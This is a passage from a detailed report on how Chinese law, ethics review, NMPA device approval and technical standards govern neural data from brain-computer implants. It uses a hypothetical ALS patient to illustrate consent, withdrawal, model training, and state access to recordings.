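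Article 16 helps most when a patient feels pressure to consent because they depend on the implant. It bars a handler from withholding a product or service because someone refuses or withdraws consent, unless the data are necessary for providing it. A maker could not lawfully switch off Lin's decoder because she refused to let the company train a shared model on her text. In practice, the maker would first decide what is "necessary", and Lin would have to challenge that decision while relying on the maker's software.

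The PIPL is much less helpful on ownership. *脑机接口治理规范，在于兼顾科技创新与生命底线* (2026), published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, describes a compliance director who showed a draft consent form with three boxes under "ownership of neural data", all blank. The director said that no single company could settle the question, and that without clear rules patients were afraid to sign and investors afraid to invest. The PIPL would not determine which box the company should tick, because it gives people rights to know about and decide on the use of their information but doesn't make them its owners. Those rights don't depend on ownership, so ticking a box marked "company" should not cancel Lin's right to withdraw.

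Patients who cannot communicate at all are in a weaker position. Article 31 lets a parent or guardian consent for a child under 14, but the PIPL has no similar rule for an adult with locked-in syndrome. Qiushi describes China's system of proxy consent as incomplete. Since ALS gets worse over time, it would help Lin to put her wishes about data in writing while she can still confirm them.

### Assessing, withdrawing, copying and correcting

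Article 55 requires a handler to carry out an impact assessment before it uses sensitive information, passes personal information to another handler, or hires an outside company to process it. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover whether the use is lawful and necessary, how it affects people, what the security risks are, and whether the protection matches those risks. The handler must keep the report for at least three years.

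A serious assessment of Lin's implant would include the hospital's own test results on unintended text and inner speech. The PIPL gives her no explicit right to read the assessment report, although Article 48 lets her ask the handler to explain its rules for handling personal data. A hospital could still show patients a summary. If it has no report, she could raise that breach in a complaint.

Lin can withdraw consent under Article 15, and the handler must make it convenient to do so. Article 47 then requires the handler to delete her data. If deletion is technically difficult, or another law requires the records to be kept for a set period, the handler may only store the data and keep it secure. Lin could therefore remove her recordings from a research project while the hospital kept her surgical notes. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of her data unlawful, including any training of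 a model before she withdrew.

Article 45 entitles her to a copy of her personal information "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline in days and no file format. A hospital could give her four terabytes of raw signal that no other maker's software can open. The same article provides for transferring her data to a handler she chooses, under conditions set by Article 25 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. The handler must be able to verify who is asking, the data must have been collected with consent or under a contract, and the transfer must be technically feasible and not harm anyone else's rights. A maker might refuse to transfer her decoder by claiming that it isn't technically feasible.

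The right to correct personal information under Article 46 is unusually important for decoded text. Suppose the archive contains "I want to buy a flat" but Lin meant "sell". She can ask for a correction, and the handler must check her claim before changing the text. If the handler has deleted the raw signal to protect her privacy, it may have no recording to check against. A practical solution would be to note her objection beside the sentence.

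Article 49 deals with a person's data after death, which is a concern for someone with ALS. Close relatives may consult, copy, correct or delete the information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. If Lin made no arrangement, her daughter might be able to ask for years of decoded conversation, including what Lin said about her to other people. A line in the consent form could prevent this, but few patients would know to ask for it.

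If data has leaked or may have leaked, Article 57 requires the handler to act at once and notify the authorities and the people affected. The handler may skip notifying patients if its measures effectively prevent harm, unless the authorities disagree. The rule only helps if the hospital notices the leak, and it might miss a leak of files as small as Lin's text.

### Anonymous recordings and trained models

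Article 4 excludes anonymised information from the law. Under Article 73, data are anonymous only if they cannot be used to identify a specific person and the anonymisation cannot be reversed. A hospital that removes names but keeps a list linking codes to patients does not meet this test. A partner company that receives the coded recordings without the list might argue that it holds only anonymous data. The definition of de-identified data fits these recordings better, because the hospital still has the information needed to identify Lin.

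If a handler meets the test, Lin loses her PIPL rights over that copy. The handler can use it for a new purpose without asking her and doesn't have to delete it when she withdraws. Handlers therefore have a strong incentive to call data anonymous, even if their technique doesn't work on brain recordings. Lin's one remaining argument is that a handler needs a legal ground for anonymising her recordings, because Article 4 counts processing as a form of handling. A consent form should ask about that step separately.

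Yang and Jiang's *Regulating neural data processing in the age of BCIs* identifies three gaps in data laws: neural data that no longer count as personal, exceptions for research, and consent that a patient gives only once. The PIPL partly addresses the last gap by requiring new consent when the purpose of processing changes. But a handler that states a broad purpose at the start is less likely to need new consent later.

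Trained models are harder to classify than recordings. A developer would argue that a shared model does not relate to an identifiable person because no part of it is specific to Lin. Lin's lawyer would have a better case that the model is personal data if someone could extract her recordings from it or use it to recognise her.

If Lin won that argument, Article 47 would require the developer to stop using the model for anything but storage, because removing one patient's data from a finished model is technically difficult. A court might hesitate to let one person's withdrawal shut down a model that helps hundreds of people speak. The developer would also cite Article 15, since Lin had consented when the training took place. Her legal position is therefore much stronger if she refuses before training than if she objects afterwards.

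### Data classes and rules that name brain data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also sorts data by the harm a leak or misuse could cause, but this includes harm to national security and the public interest as well as to individuals' rights. Article 21 gives stricter protection to "important data", which regional and sectoral authorities list in catalogues. It gives the strictest protection to "core data", which bear on national security, the economy's lifelines and major public interests. All other data are in practice general data. China's information security standards committee published guidance on this sorting in *网络安全标准实践指南* (2021).

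One patient's recordings can therefore be highly sensitive under the PIPL and still be general data under the Data Security Law. A national pool of brain recordings is more likely to count as important data. If it did, its operator would have to appoint someone responsible for security and send regular risk assessments to the authorities. These duties might make theft less likely, but they would not give Lin any say over how the operator used her data.

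Some duties also depend on how many people's data a handler holds, a measure that suits apps better than implants. DLA Piper reports that the national standard calls for a data protection officer once a handler has sensitive information on more than 100,000 people. A large hospital could easily reach that number, but an implant maker with 50 patients would not, even if it stored hundreds of terabytes of their brain signals.

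Neither the Data Security Law nor the Network Data Security Management Regulations mention neural data. In November 2026, Qiushi concluded that China still had no legally binding rules specifically for them. Several voluntary or technical documents do name brain data:

- The NMPA issued a standard in September 2026 on the quality of EEG datasets for AI in medical BCIs, covering collection, labelling and storage, according to Legal Daily's *我国脑机接口加速“接入”现实* (2026).
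- A federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi published *脑机接口数据采集与存储规范* (2025), a specification for collecting and storing BCI data. It is an industry-association standard, so a hospital in Shanghai has no obligation to follow it.

China is also issuing more national standards for BCIs, and CGTN reported a new batch in April 2026. A standard that defines terms or measures data quality can make recordings easier to share without giving the patient more control, so the number of standards is a poor measure of privacy protection.

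Shenzhen may go further than national law. Qiushi reports that the city is exploring separate written authorisation for collecting brain data, as well as graded protection. The PIPL requires separate consent for sensitive information, but the consent must be written only where another law or regulation requires it. Written authorisation would make it easier to prove what a patient had agreed to.

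The city's justice and science bureaus released a draft BCI regulation for comment in September that is mainly a plan to build an industry. Southern Metropolis Daily's *深圳出手！剑指脑机接口创新策源地和产业集聚地* (2026) lists research support, wider use of products, ethics review and faster device approval among the draft's measures. Article 8, as published in Securities Times's *深圳重磅公布，事关脑机接口* (2026), encourages universities, institutes and leading companies to share their data and samples, with subsidies for those that qualify. Subsidizing sharing makes a strong consent rule more necessary. Lin lives in Shanghai, so the regulation would not protect her even if Shenzhen adopted it.

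Other 2026 proposals were less specific or less advanced. In March, Wang Jian'an, a hospital president and member of China's top political advisory body, proposed both support for BCI devices and an "ethics and safety barrier", Zhoushan Evening News (2026) reported. Such proposals do not bind the legislature. A revision of the general national specification on personal information security was open for comment until August 16, according to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026).

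### The argument over a special category

Chinese lawyers disagree about whether neural data need rules of their own. In *脑机接口，当大脑可以被“读写”……* (2026), Xie Yuanyang, who teaches civil law at China University of Political Science and Law, argues that neural data deserve special status because a person's patterns of brain activity are stable and cannot be taken back once someone else has them. Xie's second reason is that brain signals can reveal a tendency before the person has consciously decided. Xie wants the existing Civil Code and PIPL to include dedicated rules forbidding unauthorised collection and commercial use.

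The argument from permanence is weaker because it applies equally to fingerprints and genes, and the PIPL already covers biometric information. The argument from prediction has better support. Nancy Smith's implant detected her intention to press a piano key before she consciously tried, which is an example of what Xie describes, and a fingerprint reveals nothing similar. Consent cannot fully solve this problem because people cannot know in advance what a recording will show about them.

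Chen Luxia, a law lecturer at Beijing University of Chinese Medicine, argues against a new right to mental privacy in *精神隐私可以成为新兴权利吗?* (2024). Chen says ordinary and mental privacy protect the same interests in dignity and freedom, so separating them would artificially divide body from mind. Chen also argues that brain data are no more sensitive than other data the law already protects. A new right would not restore people's control over information decoded from their unconscious activity, because they still would not know it was there.

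That last point is a good objection to proposals that rely on consent, but it does not rule out banning particular uses. For example, a rule against using neural data to set insurance premiums would protect people who had no idea what their recordings revealed, and it would not require a new fundamental right.

Others disagree mainly about timing. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Legal Daily that existing product quality laws, data security laws and ethics review rules are enough for BCIs at their current stage. He also warned against marketing that exaggerates the technology's power over the mind. Liu Shuang of Tianjin University agreed that a special law should wait, but wanted ministries to fill the gaps first with rules and standards that treat implants differently from headsets, and medical devices differently from consumer products.

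Some proposals focus on how protection would work. Chen Tinglang argues in *脑机接口数据使用与保护研究* (2026) for consent that patients renew as the uses of their data change, limits on what handlers may do with the data, and outside supervision. Zhao Yu proposes in *论脑机接口技术背景下大脑隐私的保护路径* (2026) different levels of protection for different stages of the technology. Wang Yuxin calls in *神经数据保护的法理阐释与规范构造* (2026) for an international declaration that would lead to regional laws and eventually a global convention. That would probably take many years, while hospitals could adopt Chen's renewable consent now.

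Labelling neural data a "special category" would by itself change little for Lin, because her recordings already count as sensitive health information. It would matter more to someone with a consumer headset. The new category would not cover anonymous data or trained models unless lawmakers extended it to both. The most useful change for implant patients would be to require separate authorisation for neural data without exception, which Qiushi supports. That would stop a maker from relying on its contract to avoid Article 29. The rule would need some allowance for emergencies, when a doctor may have to read an implant's data while the patient is unconscious.

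### Complaints, penalties and cases

Lin's cheapest option is to complain under Article 65 to the authorities, who must deal with the complaint promptly and tell her the outcome. If a handler rejects her request to see or delete her data, it has to explain why, and Article 50 lets her sue. If she claims damages, Article 69 requires the handler to prove that it was not at fault. She would still have to show harm, which is difficult when someone has copied a recording and done nothing visible with it. Courts can base compensation on her loss or on the handler's gain.

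Article 66 sets two levels of penalty:

| Violation | Penalty for the organisation | Fine for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Order to correct and loss of unlawful income; a fine of up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Grave | Fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue; possible suspension of business or loss of licence | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and possibly a ban from senior posts |

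A company that uses recordings unlawfully but stops when ordered may avoid the lower fine. Suspending an implant maker's business, one of the harshest measures, could also cut off patients who depend on its servers. A regulator would need to stop the misuse while keeping the decoders running.

The best-known Chinese penalty involving biometric data came in July 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under the PIPL and other laws. The regulator found that Didi had excessively collected 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers. The case shows that fines can far exceed 50 million yuan for a company with large revenue, but Didi had hundreds of millions of users and the case involved many other violations.

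An individual has also sued successfully to have biometric data deleted. Guo Bing, a law academic, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that wanted annual pass holders to switch from fingerprint to face scans. The courts awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. On appeal in April 2021, before the PIPL took effect, the park was also ordered to delete his fingerprints. The small award suggests that a patient would sue to get data deleted rather than for money.

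Neither case involved a BCI company or brain recordings, so neither settles whether a shared model counts as personal information or how a court would value a stolen brain signal. In November 2026, Qiushi still listed responsibility for neural data, from collection to destruction, among the field's open questions. Regulators can examine how neural data is handled without waiting for a lawsuit. Article 54 requires handlers to audit their own compliance regularly, and Article 64 allows the authorities to order an outside audit if they find a relatively large risk or if a security incident has occurred. Lin can ask the hospital and the maker when they were each last audited and whether the audit covered the implant's data.

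## Applying the rules on research ethics, device approval and technical standards

The PIPL covers Lin's recordings whether she is taking part in a trial or has bought her implant. Other checks depend on the stage. An ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts, the NMPA decides whether the maker may sell the device, and technical standards guide how developers build and test it. This leaves a gap after the sale, because the ethics committee, which reviews consent and privacy, has no role in ordinary commercial use. The NMPA still supervises the product, but it mainly checks whether the product is safe and works.

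### Ethics review during a trial

In February 2024, China's science ministry published ethics guidelines specifically for BCI research. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a Communist Party body, wrote them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024). The subcommittee took a broad view of neural data, treating them as private because they reflect a participant's mental state, health, personality and even "wealth information".

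Under the guidelines, researchers need written consent from the participant, a guardian or a legal representative. A guardian or representative can therefore consent for adults who cannot communicate, for whom the PIPL has no specific rule. The ethics committee approves the consent form and the way researchers present it. If new risks emerge, researchers must ask for consent again. Participants may leave at any stage without conditions.

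The committee should also approve which data the team collects and who may open them. If Lin's trial followed this advice, the committee would have a list of the people and organisations with access to her raw signals and decoded text. She can ask to see it. The guidelines also recommend encryption, identity checks on connected devices, long-term security testing and transparency to participants about how their brain signals are handled.

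The guidelines give less advice on what happens after a trial. Doctors should decide whether to remove the implant based on the patient's condition, but the guidelines don't specify what should happen to the recordings. They also don't explain whether a participant who leaves can have her data deleted or removed from a trained model.

The guidelines are not binding. In its cover notice, the ministry offers them to research institutions and staff for "reference", and they contain no penalties. A hospital could legally ignore the advice on access lists, but it would still have to meet its PIPL duties. In 2025, the ministry added a second guideline for medical research using neurotechnology in general. According to *Ethical Innovation in Neurotechnology* (Wang and Liu, 2025), it sets seven requirements for collecting and analysing neural data and for altering brain activity, including privacy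 protection and data security.

Two sets of binding rules from 2023 give ethics committees their authority. The first is the Ethical Review Measures for Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans, which the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued that February. A hospital must get its committee's approval before it starts research on patients or on their identifiable data. Article 32 allows an exemption for some studies, including those that use anonymised data, but only if the research harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. A pool like iBRAIN, which lets companies train models, would have difficulty meeting the condition on commercial interests even if the hospitals had removed every name.

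The second is the provisional Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, issued by ten government and party bodies and in force since December 2023. The committee must check that a project's handling of data complies with privacy and data security law and that the team has a plan for responding to a leak. An annex lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts, including clinical research on invasive BCIs for neurological or psychiatric disease. Lin's trial would probably qualify. For projects on this list, the committee should normally check progress at least every six months.

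The institution can skip the second review if a government approval process already makes ethical compliance a condition. A patient can therefore ask whether outside experts reviewed her trial and, if not, which approval replaced their review.

Enforcement starts inside the hospital, which sets up its own ethics committee. Local and sector authorities supervise the committee, and the science ministry coordinates nationally. This puts the first check close to the patient, but the committee may have to judge a project that brings its own hospital money and prestige. The 2023 measures help by requiring the committee to include members from outside the institution, and they leave the punishment of serious violations to other laws.

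Withdrawal is also limited in trials meant to support a product's approval. China's 2022 rules for device trials require the hospital to keep trial records for ten years after the trial ends, and the sponsoring company to keep them for as long as anyone uses the device. If Lin withdrew, the hospital might have to keep some of the data already in its trial records. The rule is a reason to store those records securely, but it doesn't permit the company to train a new model on them.

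### Moving from trial to sale

These ethics rules do not govern ordinary sales. If Lin buys an approved implant and the maker uses her recordings only to run it, this is not research, so no ethics committee has to approve the data handling. A committee becomes involved if the hospital or maker later studies her recordings. However, work that a company labels "product improvement" could escape the committee's review if it is not counted as research.

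Patients may find it hard to tell whether they are being offered a trial or an approved product. China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) describes a plan to start using Beinao-1 in qualified top hospitals across the country in 2027, which the newspaper calls a pilot deployment. The implant's maker plans to apply for registration the same year. A patient offered a pilot implant should ask whether the NMPA has approved it for sale. If it has not, she is probably a research participant, whatever the hospital calls the programme, and should receive a consent form that an ethics committee has approved.

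### What a Class III device must show

The NMPA published its first classification rules for medical BCIs on June 30, 2026, more than three months after it approved NEO. *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices*, by the regulatory consultancy Cisema, explains that a medical BCI must measure signals from the central nervous system, decode them in real time and interact with the patient or an external device. The device's purpose must be to improve, restore or replace a function of the nervous system. Every implant that meets this definition is in Class III.

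Headsets can fall into a lower class in one case. A headset that helps stroke patients practise moving their limbs may be Class II if it doesn't use AI. Adding AI moves it to Class III because, according to the NMPA, an algorithm could misread the patient's intention and cause an injury by moving a limb at the wrong time. Under these rules, how much the AI reveals about the patient doesn't affect the product's risk class.

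To register a Class III device, the maker must submit a risk analysis, technical specifications, test reports, clinical evidence, instructions for users and proof of a working quality system. The NMPA's 2022 guidelines on cybersecurity and on AI software explain what to include about data.

The cybersecurity guidance applies to devices that exchange data electronically or that people can access remotely, so it would cover a wireless implant. It lists 22 capabilities for the maker to consider, such as checking users' identities, encrypting stored and transmitted data, keeping access logs and removing identifying details. If a capability doesn't apply, the maker has to explain why. Under the AI guidance, the developer should state where the training data came from, who labelled them, how it removed identifying details and whether the test data were separate from the training data.

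Both documents help reviewers judge an application, but neither is a law. They also leave important privacy questions open. Encryption can stop a thief from reading Lin's text, but it doesn't prevent the company that holds the key from using the text for marketing. A developer can describe exactly where its training data came from without showing that the patients agreed to its use in training.

Clinical trials add little evidence about data security. Suppose nobody's recordings leaked in a trial of 32 patients, the number in the NEO trial. If each patient had faced the same independent risk, *p*, the chance of seeing no leak would be:

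(1 − p)³²

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9 percent. The risk could therefore be fairly high even if the trial had no leaks. The real uncertainty is greater because leaks are not independent. One stolen password could expose all 32 patients, or nobody might attack the server until the product had many more users. Security tests and an inspection of the system are much better evidence than the absence of leaks in a small trial.

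Published accounts of NEO's approval focus on its hardware and medical use. Fierce Biotech's *China approves first brain-computer interface implant for paralyzed patients*, for example, relays the NMPA's description of the implanted electrodes, the glove and the eligible patients. These details don't show where Neuracle stores recordings or whether it trains other models on them. The NMPA's review centre publishes technical reports on some novel devices after approval. If it publishes one on NEO, the most relevant sections would be those on software and cybersecurity, which should cover the clinical management software as well as the decoder.

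### Software outside the approved system

In principle, the NMPA evaluates a BCI as a complete system, including its software. The review should therefore cover a language model if the device needs it to turn Lin's signals into sentences. It probably would not cover a chatbot that she opens later through an ordinary app. Her hospital can check what was covered by comparing the software on her bedside computer with the version and functions listed in the registration documents.

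Some analysis of her recordings could also fall outside the BCI rules. China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors, reports that the rules exclude standalone EEG software that doesn't decode signals and provide feedback in real time. If a company used such software to search old recordings for signs of fatigue, the classification rules for BCIs would not apply. The PIPL still would, and other device rules might, particularly if the company claimed to diagnose an illness.

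Products for games or cognitive enhancement fall outside device regulation if their makers avoid medical claims. Wang Xiaoyu (2026), in *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*, reports that these products must carry a statement that they are "not for medical purposes". The statement protects buyers from false hopes of treatment. Buyers can also learn from it that the NMPA has not reviewed the product's security as part of a device registration.

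Approval can also go out of date when the maker changes the software. Under the AI guidance, a change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a new NMPA decision, but the maker can handle minor changes through its own quality system. In Announcement No. 63 of 2025, the NMPA proposed simpler requirements for AI devices whose core algorithm stays the same but whose performance improves. Retraining a decoder on recordings from more patients could fit that description.

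A simpler process benefits patients like Lin, who might wait less time for a decoder that makes fewer mistakes. But it also makes it easier for a company to turn users' recordings into an improved product. An application to change the software should therefore state whose recordings the developer used and whether those people agreed, but the announcement does not require this.

The NMPA's monitoring after approval is similarly limited, because China's rules define an adverse event as one that causes or could cause bodily harm during normal use of a device. A decoder closing the glove at the wrong moment could qualify, but the theft of a recording normally would not. For theft, the PIPL's duty to report leaks is the more useful protection for Lin. The 2025 announcement includes plans for more detailed categories of adverse events for AI devices, and the NMPA could include security failures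 that threaten patients' safety in them.

New manufacturing rules, which took full effect in November 2026, include access controls, audit trails and backups. *Medical Device Regulatory Updates in China* (Li Yijie, 2026) presents these as requirements for companies' electronic production records, which help inspectors trace a faulty implant to its batch. A company could meet these requirements and still keep Lin's conversations longer than it should.

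### What priority review speeds up

In December 2025, the NMPA added implantable BCIs to its list of advanced devices eligible for priority approval. The notice includes implants for lost movement, sensation or speech, and for neurological or psychiatric disease. A speech implant like Lin's would therefore qualify.

Priority moves an application ahead of others in the queue. The review centre first decides whether the product qualifies and publishes its decision so that others can object. An application that doesn't qualify goes through the normal process. The notice doesn't reduce the evidence a maker must submit or change the data requirements.

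NeuroXess and StairMed entered a different programme, the special review for innovative devices, which gives companies more contact with reviewers before and during the application. Announcement No. 63 goes further, with plans to start some review work while products are still in development and to inspect companies' quality systems earlier. Early contact could improve privacy. If a reviewer asks where the decoder will run before the design is final, the maker can still move it from the company's server to the patient's computer. That change would be much harder after a trial.

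Priority review could leave reviewers less time for questions that don't affect whether the device works. There is no public evidence that this happened with NEO. A fair test would compare priority and ordinary applications on the security questions reviewers asked and how long makers took to fix the problems. The NMPA could publish those figures without revealing trade secrets.

### The NMPA's three BCI standards

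The NMPA has issued three standards for medical BCIs. YY/T 1987, which took effect in January 2026, defines terms. YY/T 1996 explains how to test implants that sense brain activity and respond by stimulating the brain. The newest, YY/T 2029—2026, sets quality requirements for EEG datasets that developers use with AI. The NMPA published its notice, dated August 24, 2026, on September 14, and the standard takes effect on September 1, 2027.

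Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) reports that the standard covers how data is collected, processed, annotated, stored and accessed, and how to test a dataset's quality. Annotation means labelling each recording, for example with the movement or sentence the patient attempted. The standard applies to datasets used in research and development, production and quality control.

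A CCTV report, republished as 中国上海自贸试验区's *全球首个人工智能+脑机接口标准中国首发，将于2027年9月1日起正式实施* (2026), explains why the NMPA wanted common rules. Li Shu, who helped draft the standard, said that some teams recorded 64 channels and others 128, and that sampling rates ranged from 2 to 1,000 samples a second. To capture a signal, developers must sample it at more than twice its highest frequency. The NeuroXess speech decoder uses activity of up to 170 cycles a second, so it needs more than 340 samples a second and could not use recordings made at 2 samples a second, however many patients contributed them.

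Better data can protect Lin from a decoder that puts the wrong words on her screen, but data quality and privacy are separate matters, even when they concern the same step. The questions in this table illustrate the difference and are not quotations from the standard.

| Step | A data quality question | A privacy question |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Did the team record the electrode positions and sampling rate? | Did Lin agree to recording while she was resting? |
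| Annotation | Does the label match the sentence she tried to say? | Who may read that sentence while labelling it? |
| Storage | Is the file complete and unaltered? | When will the hospital delete it? |
| Access | Can a tester open the correct version? | Can a partner company open it without her consent? |

A dataset could pass every check in the middle column even if the hospital had never asked Lin's permission. The words "storage" and "access" in a standard's summary are therefore weak evidence that the standard protects privacy. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a log of who changed a label, which helps a developer find mistakes. Lin's hospital can also use it to see who opened her file.

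Traceability can also serve both. Officials say the standard will help developers trace data to their source. That would help the hospital find Lin's files if she withdrew, as long as it kept the list matching codes to patients out of the shared dataset.

The standard also makes it easier to combine recordings from different hospitals. Zheng Jia, an official at the institute that oversees device standards, told CCTV that hospitals could not previously combine their EEG data because the formats differed. Incompatible formats were a poor privacy safeguard, but they did limit where a recording could be used. Once hospitals remove that obstacle, privacy depends more on consent and access controls.

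How the standard will apply to implants is less certain. "EEG" usually refers to recordings from the scalp, but the 2024 ethics guidelines define it as activity recorded at the surface of the brain or scalp. If the standard uses a similar definition, it would cover NeuroXess's surface electrodes and probably NEO's. StairMed's electrodes, which enter brain tissue and can record individual nerve cells, would fit less well. A maker should state whether it followed the standard and for which recordings.

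The "T" in YY/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can normally choose not to follow. But Yuan Peng, a deputy head of device registration at the NMPA, told CCTV that this standard makes data quality a compliance threshold for selling a product. Both can be true in practice, because a company that doesn't follow a recommended standard may still struggle to get approval if reviewers use it and the company offers no good alternative. Neuracle trained NEO's decoder before the standard existed, so NEO's approval doesn't show that the decoder's training data would meet it.

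China Food and Drug News reported in September 2026 that ten national and three industry standards for medical BCIs were in preparation. An existing standard, YY/T 1843-2022, covers cybersecurity for medical electrical equipment in general, and Shanghai's drug regulator included it in the same training programme as the BCI terminology standard. When a maker says that its implant "meets national standards", it is useful to ask for the standards' numbers, because a product can meet the standards for terminology and signal quality without having passed a security test.

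### Promoting and policing the same industry

In August 2025, seven government departments, including the NMPA, issued a plan to build up China's BCI industry. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), the plan aims for technical breakthroughs, an early system of standards and two or three industrial clusters by 2027, and two or three globally influential companies by 2030.

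The plan's opening commits the government to considering development and security together, and its 2030 target includes a "safe, secure, and reliable" industry. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean safety from accidents or security from deliberate harm. Neither meaning necessarily includes a patient's control over her data. A summary in Language Log's *Bioneural Frankenstein* lists the plan's five main tasks as basic research, better products, wider use, more companies and stronger industrial support, so neither data protection nor ethics is a main task. The plan is addressed to officials and state-owned bodies, so Lin could not rely on it in a complaint against a hospital.

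This means the NMPA has to decide whether an implant is good enough to sell while also helping to meet national targets for the companies that make implants. Some local authorities are in the same position. In Fujian province, the drug regulator and the data bureau both signed an August 2026 plan for the industry, 福建省科学技术厅's *福建省脑机接口科技产业发展行动计划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its goals are to produce at least five innovative smaller companies by 2027 and to develop systems that monitor emotion, fatigue and sleep. Having signed the plan, the data bureau would find it hard to deny responsibility for the privacy of emotional data.

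Developers also help write the standards. ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) names a Tianjin University BCI laboratory as a core drafter of the dataset standard. Its director, Ming Dong, told the Global Times that a shortage of standardised, high-quality EEG data was holding back large brain models (Li Xuanmin, *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*, 2026). The laboratory has the expertise to write a good technical standard, but it also stands to gain from larger shared datasets. It therefore has less reason than a patients' representative would to ask who agreed to the sharing.

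The best reply to these concerns is that approval and standards are forms of oversight. The NMPA added work for companies when it put every implant in its highest-risk class, made AI a reason for stricter classification and barred non-medical products from claiming medical benefits. A regulator that understands the technology may also ask better questions, and clear standards make it easier to show that a company failed to meet them. Supporting useful devices is also a legitimate aim, since people like Lin are harmed if a safe implant reaches them years late.

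This reply is convincing for physical safety, where the NMPA has the expertise and the power to refuse approval, but weaker for privacy. Even a completely independent device regulator could approve a safe, accurate and well-encrypted implant whose maker trained other products on patients' recordings without proper consent. The larger problem is that nobody has to check the commercial use of neural data before a sale, as an ethics committee does before a trial. The NMPA could narrow the gap by requiring makers to submit a plain list of every planned use of patients' data, which it would publish with the approval. The authorities that enforce the PIPL could then compare the list with what the company does.

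Evidence that regulators have refused applications, made manufacturers fix security problems before approval, or penalized the misuse of recordings would suggest that promotion has not weakened oversight. Fast approvals alone prove little either way, because a good application and a lenient review can both lead to a quick decision.

The table brings together the rules at each stage.

| Stage | Rule | Authority | What it says about neural data |
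|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 2024 BCI ethics guidelines (not binding) | Ethics committees may apply them | Treats neural data as private; the committee should approve what the team collects and who has access |
| Trial | Two sets of ethics review measures from 2023 (binding) | Hospital ethics committee; health, science and local authorities | Data handling must comply with privacy and security law; some invasive BCI research needs a second review |
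| Approval | Class III registration, with guidance on cybersecurity and AI | NMPA and its review centre | Covers data security and the source and quality of training data; does not settle commercial reuse |
| Approval | Priority list of December 2025 | NMPA | No change to data requirements |
| Development and production | YY/T 2029—2026, from September 1, 2027 (recommended) | NMPA | Sets quality requirements for EEG datasets, from collection to access |
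| After sale | Adverse event monitoring | NMPA and local drug regulators | Covers bodily harm; a copied recording would not normally count |
| Every stage | PIPL | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Requires a legal ground for use and gives patients rights over identifiable data |
| Industrial policy | 2025 plan for the BCI industry | Seven government departments | Sets development targets; gives patients no enforceable rights |

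## Assessing access by the state, employers and schools

Device approval and ethics review limit what hospitals and companies do with Lin's recordings, but they don't stop police or state security officials from asking for a copy. Whether officials may lawfully obtain the data, whether they can do so in practice and whether they ever have are separate questions. Commentators sometimes confuse them, for example by treating a 2017 law as proof that someone has read a patient's file.

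### What officials may demand

Critics most often quote Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in April 2018. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates it as requiring every citizen and organisation to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work, as far as the law provides. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation" when they are lawfully doing that work. China Justice Observer lists the same power in its summary of the law. These articles would cover Lin's hospital, the maker of her implant and an engineer with a maintenance account.

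The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) allows officers with the right documents to enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files (Article 16). After a strict approval process, agencies may also use "technical reconnaissance", which in practice means covert surveillance (Article 15). Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution (Article 28).

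Article 35 of the Data Security Law matters more to an ordinary patient because it also covers criminal investigations. According to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), police and state security bodies may obtain the data they need to protect national security or investigate crimes. They must first complete "strict approval procedures", and whoever holds the data must cooperate. Under Article 48, an organisation that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the staff responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the police suspected Lin's daughter of fraud, they could ask the hospital for the family's decoded conversations even if the case had no link to espionage.

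The PIPL applies to state bodies too, under Article 33. Article 34 requires them to stay within their legal powers and procedures and to take no more data than their duties require. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a state body that skips the procedure may not handle the data, even for a task that is part of its job. The hospital's lawyer could use Article 34 to narrow a request. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether Lin sent a certain message on a certain day doesn't need a year of raw signal.

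Lin would have little say. In Creemers and Webster's translation, Article 13 allows a state body to handle her data without her consent when its statutory duties require it. Article 35 requires the body to notify her unless the law requires secrecy or notice would interfere with its work. Her right to see and copy her data under Article 45 has the same exceptions. Article 36 requires state bodies to store personal information in mainland China, and Article 37 extends the rules for state bodies to other organisations that manage public affairs under a law or regulation. A public hospital is probably not acting in that role when it treats a patient, so the ordinary rules should still govern its own use of her recordings.

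### A broad duty or a limited request

Tanner reads the National Intelligence Law as imposing a broad duty to help with intelligence work. The law doesn't define "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture. It gives nobody an explicit right to refuse, and it doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help. It also doesn't set out a way to ask a court to halt an improper demand.

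The narrower reading relies on other parts of the same text. Articles 7 and 14 tie cooperation to lawful intelligence work. Article 8 requires that work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose personal information. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about acts that endanger national security and involve foreign organisations or individuals. On this reading, a hospital must answer a properly approved request about a particular matter, but it need not volunteer recordings or give an agency a permanent connection to its server.

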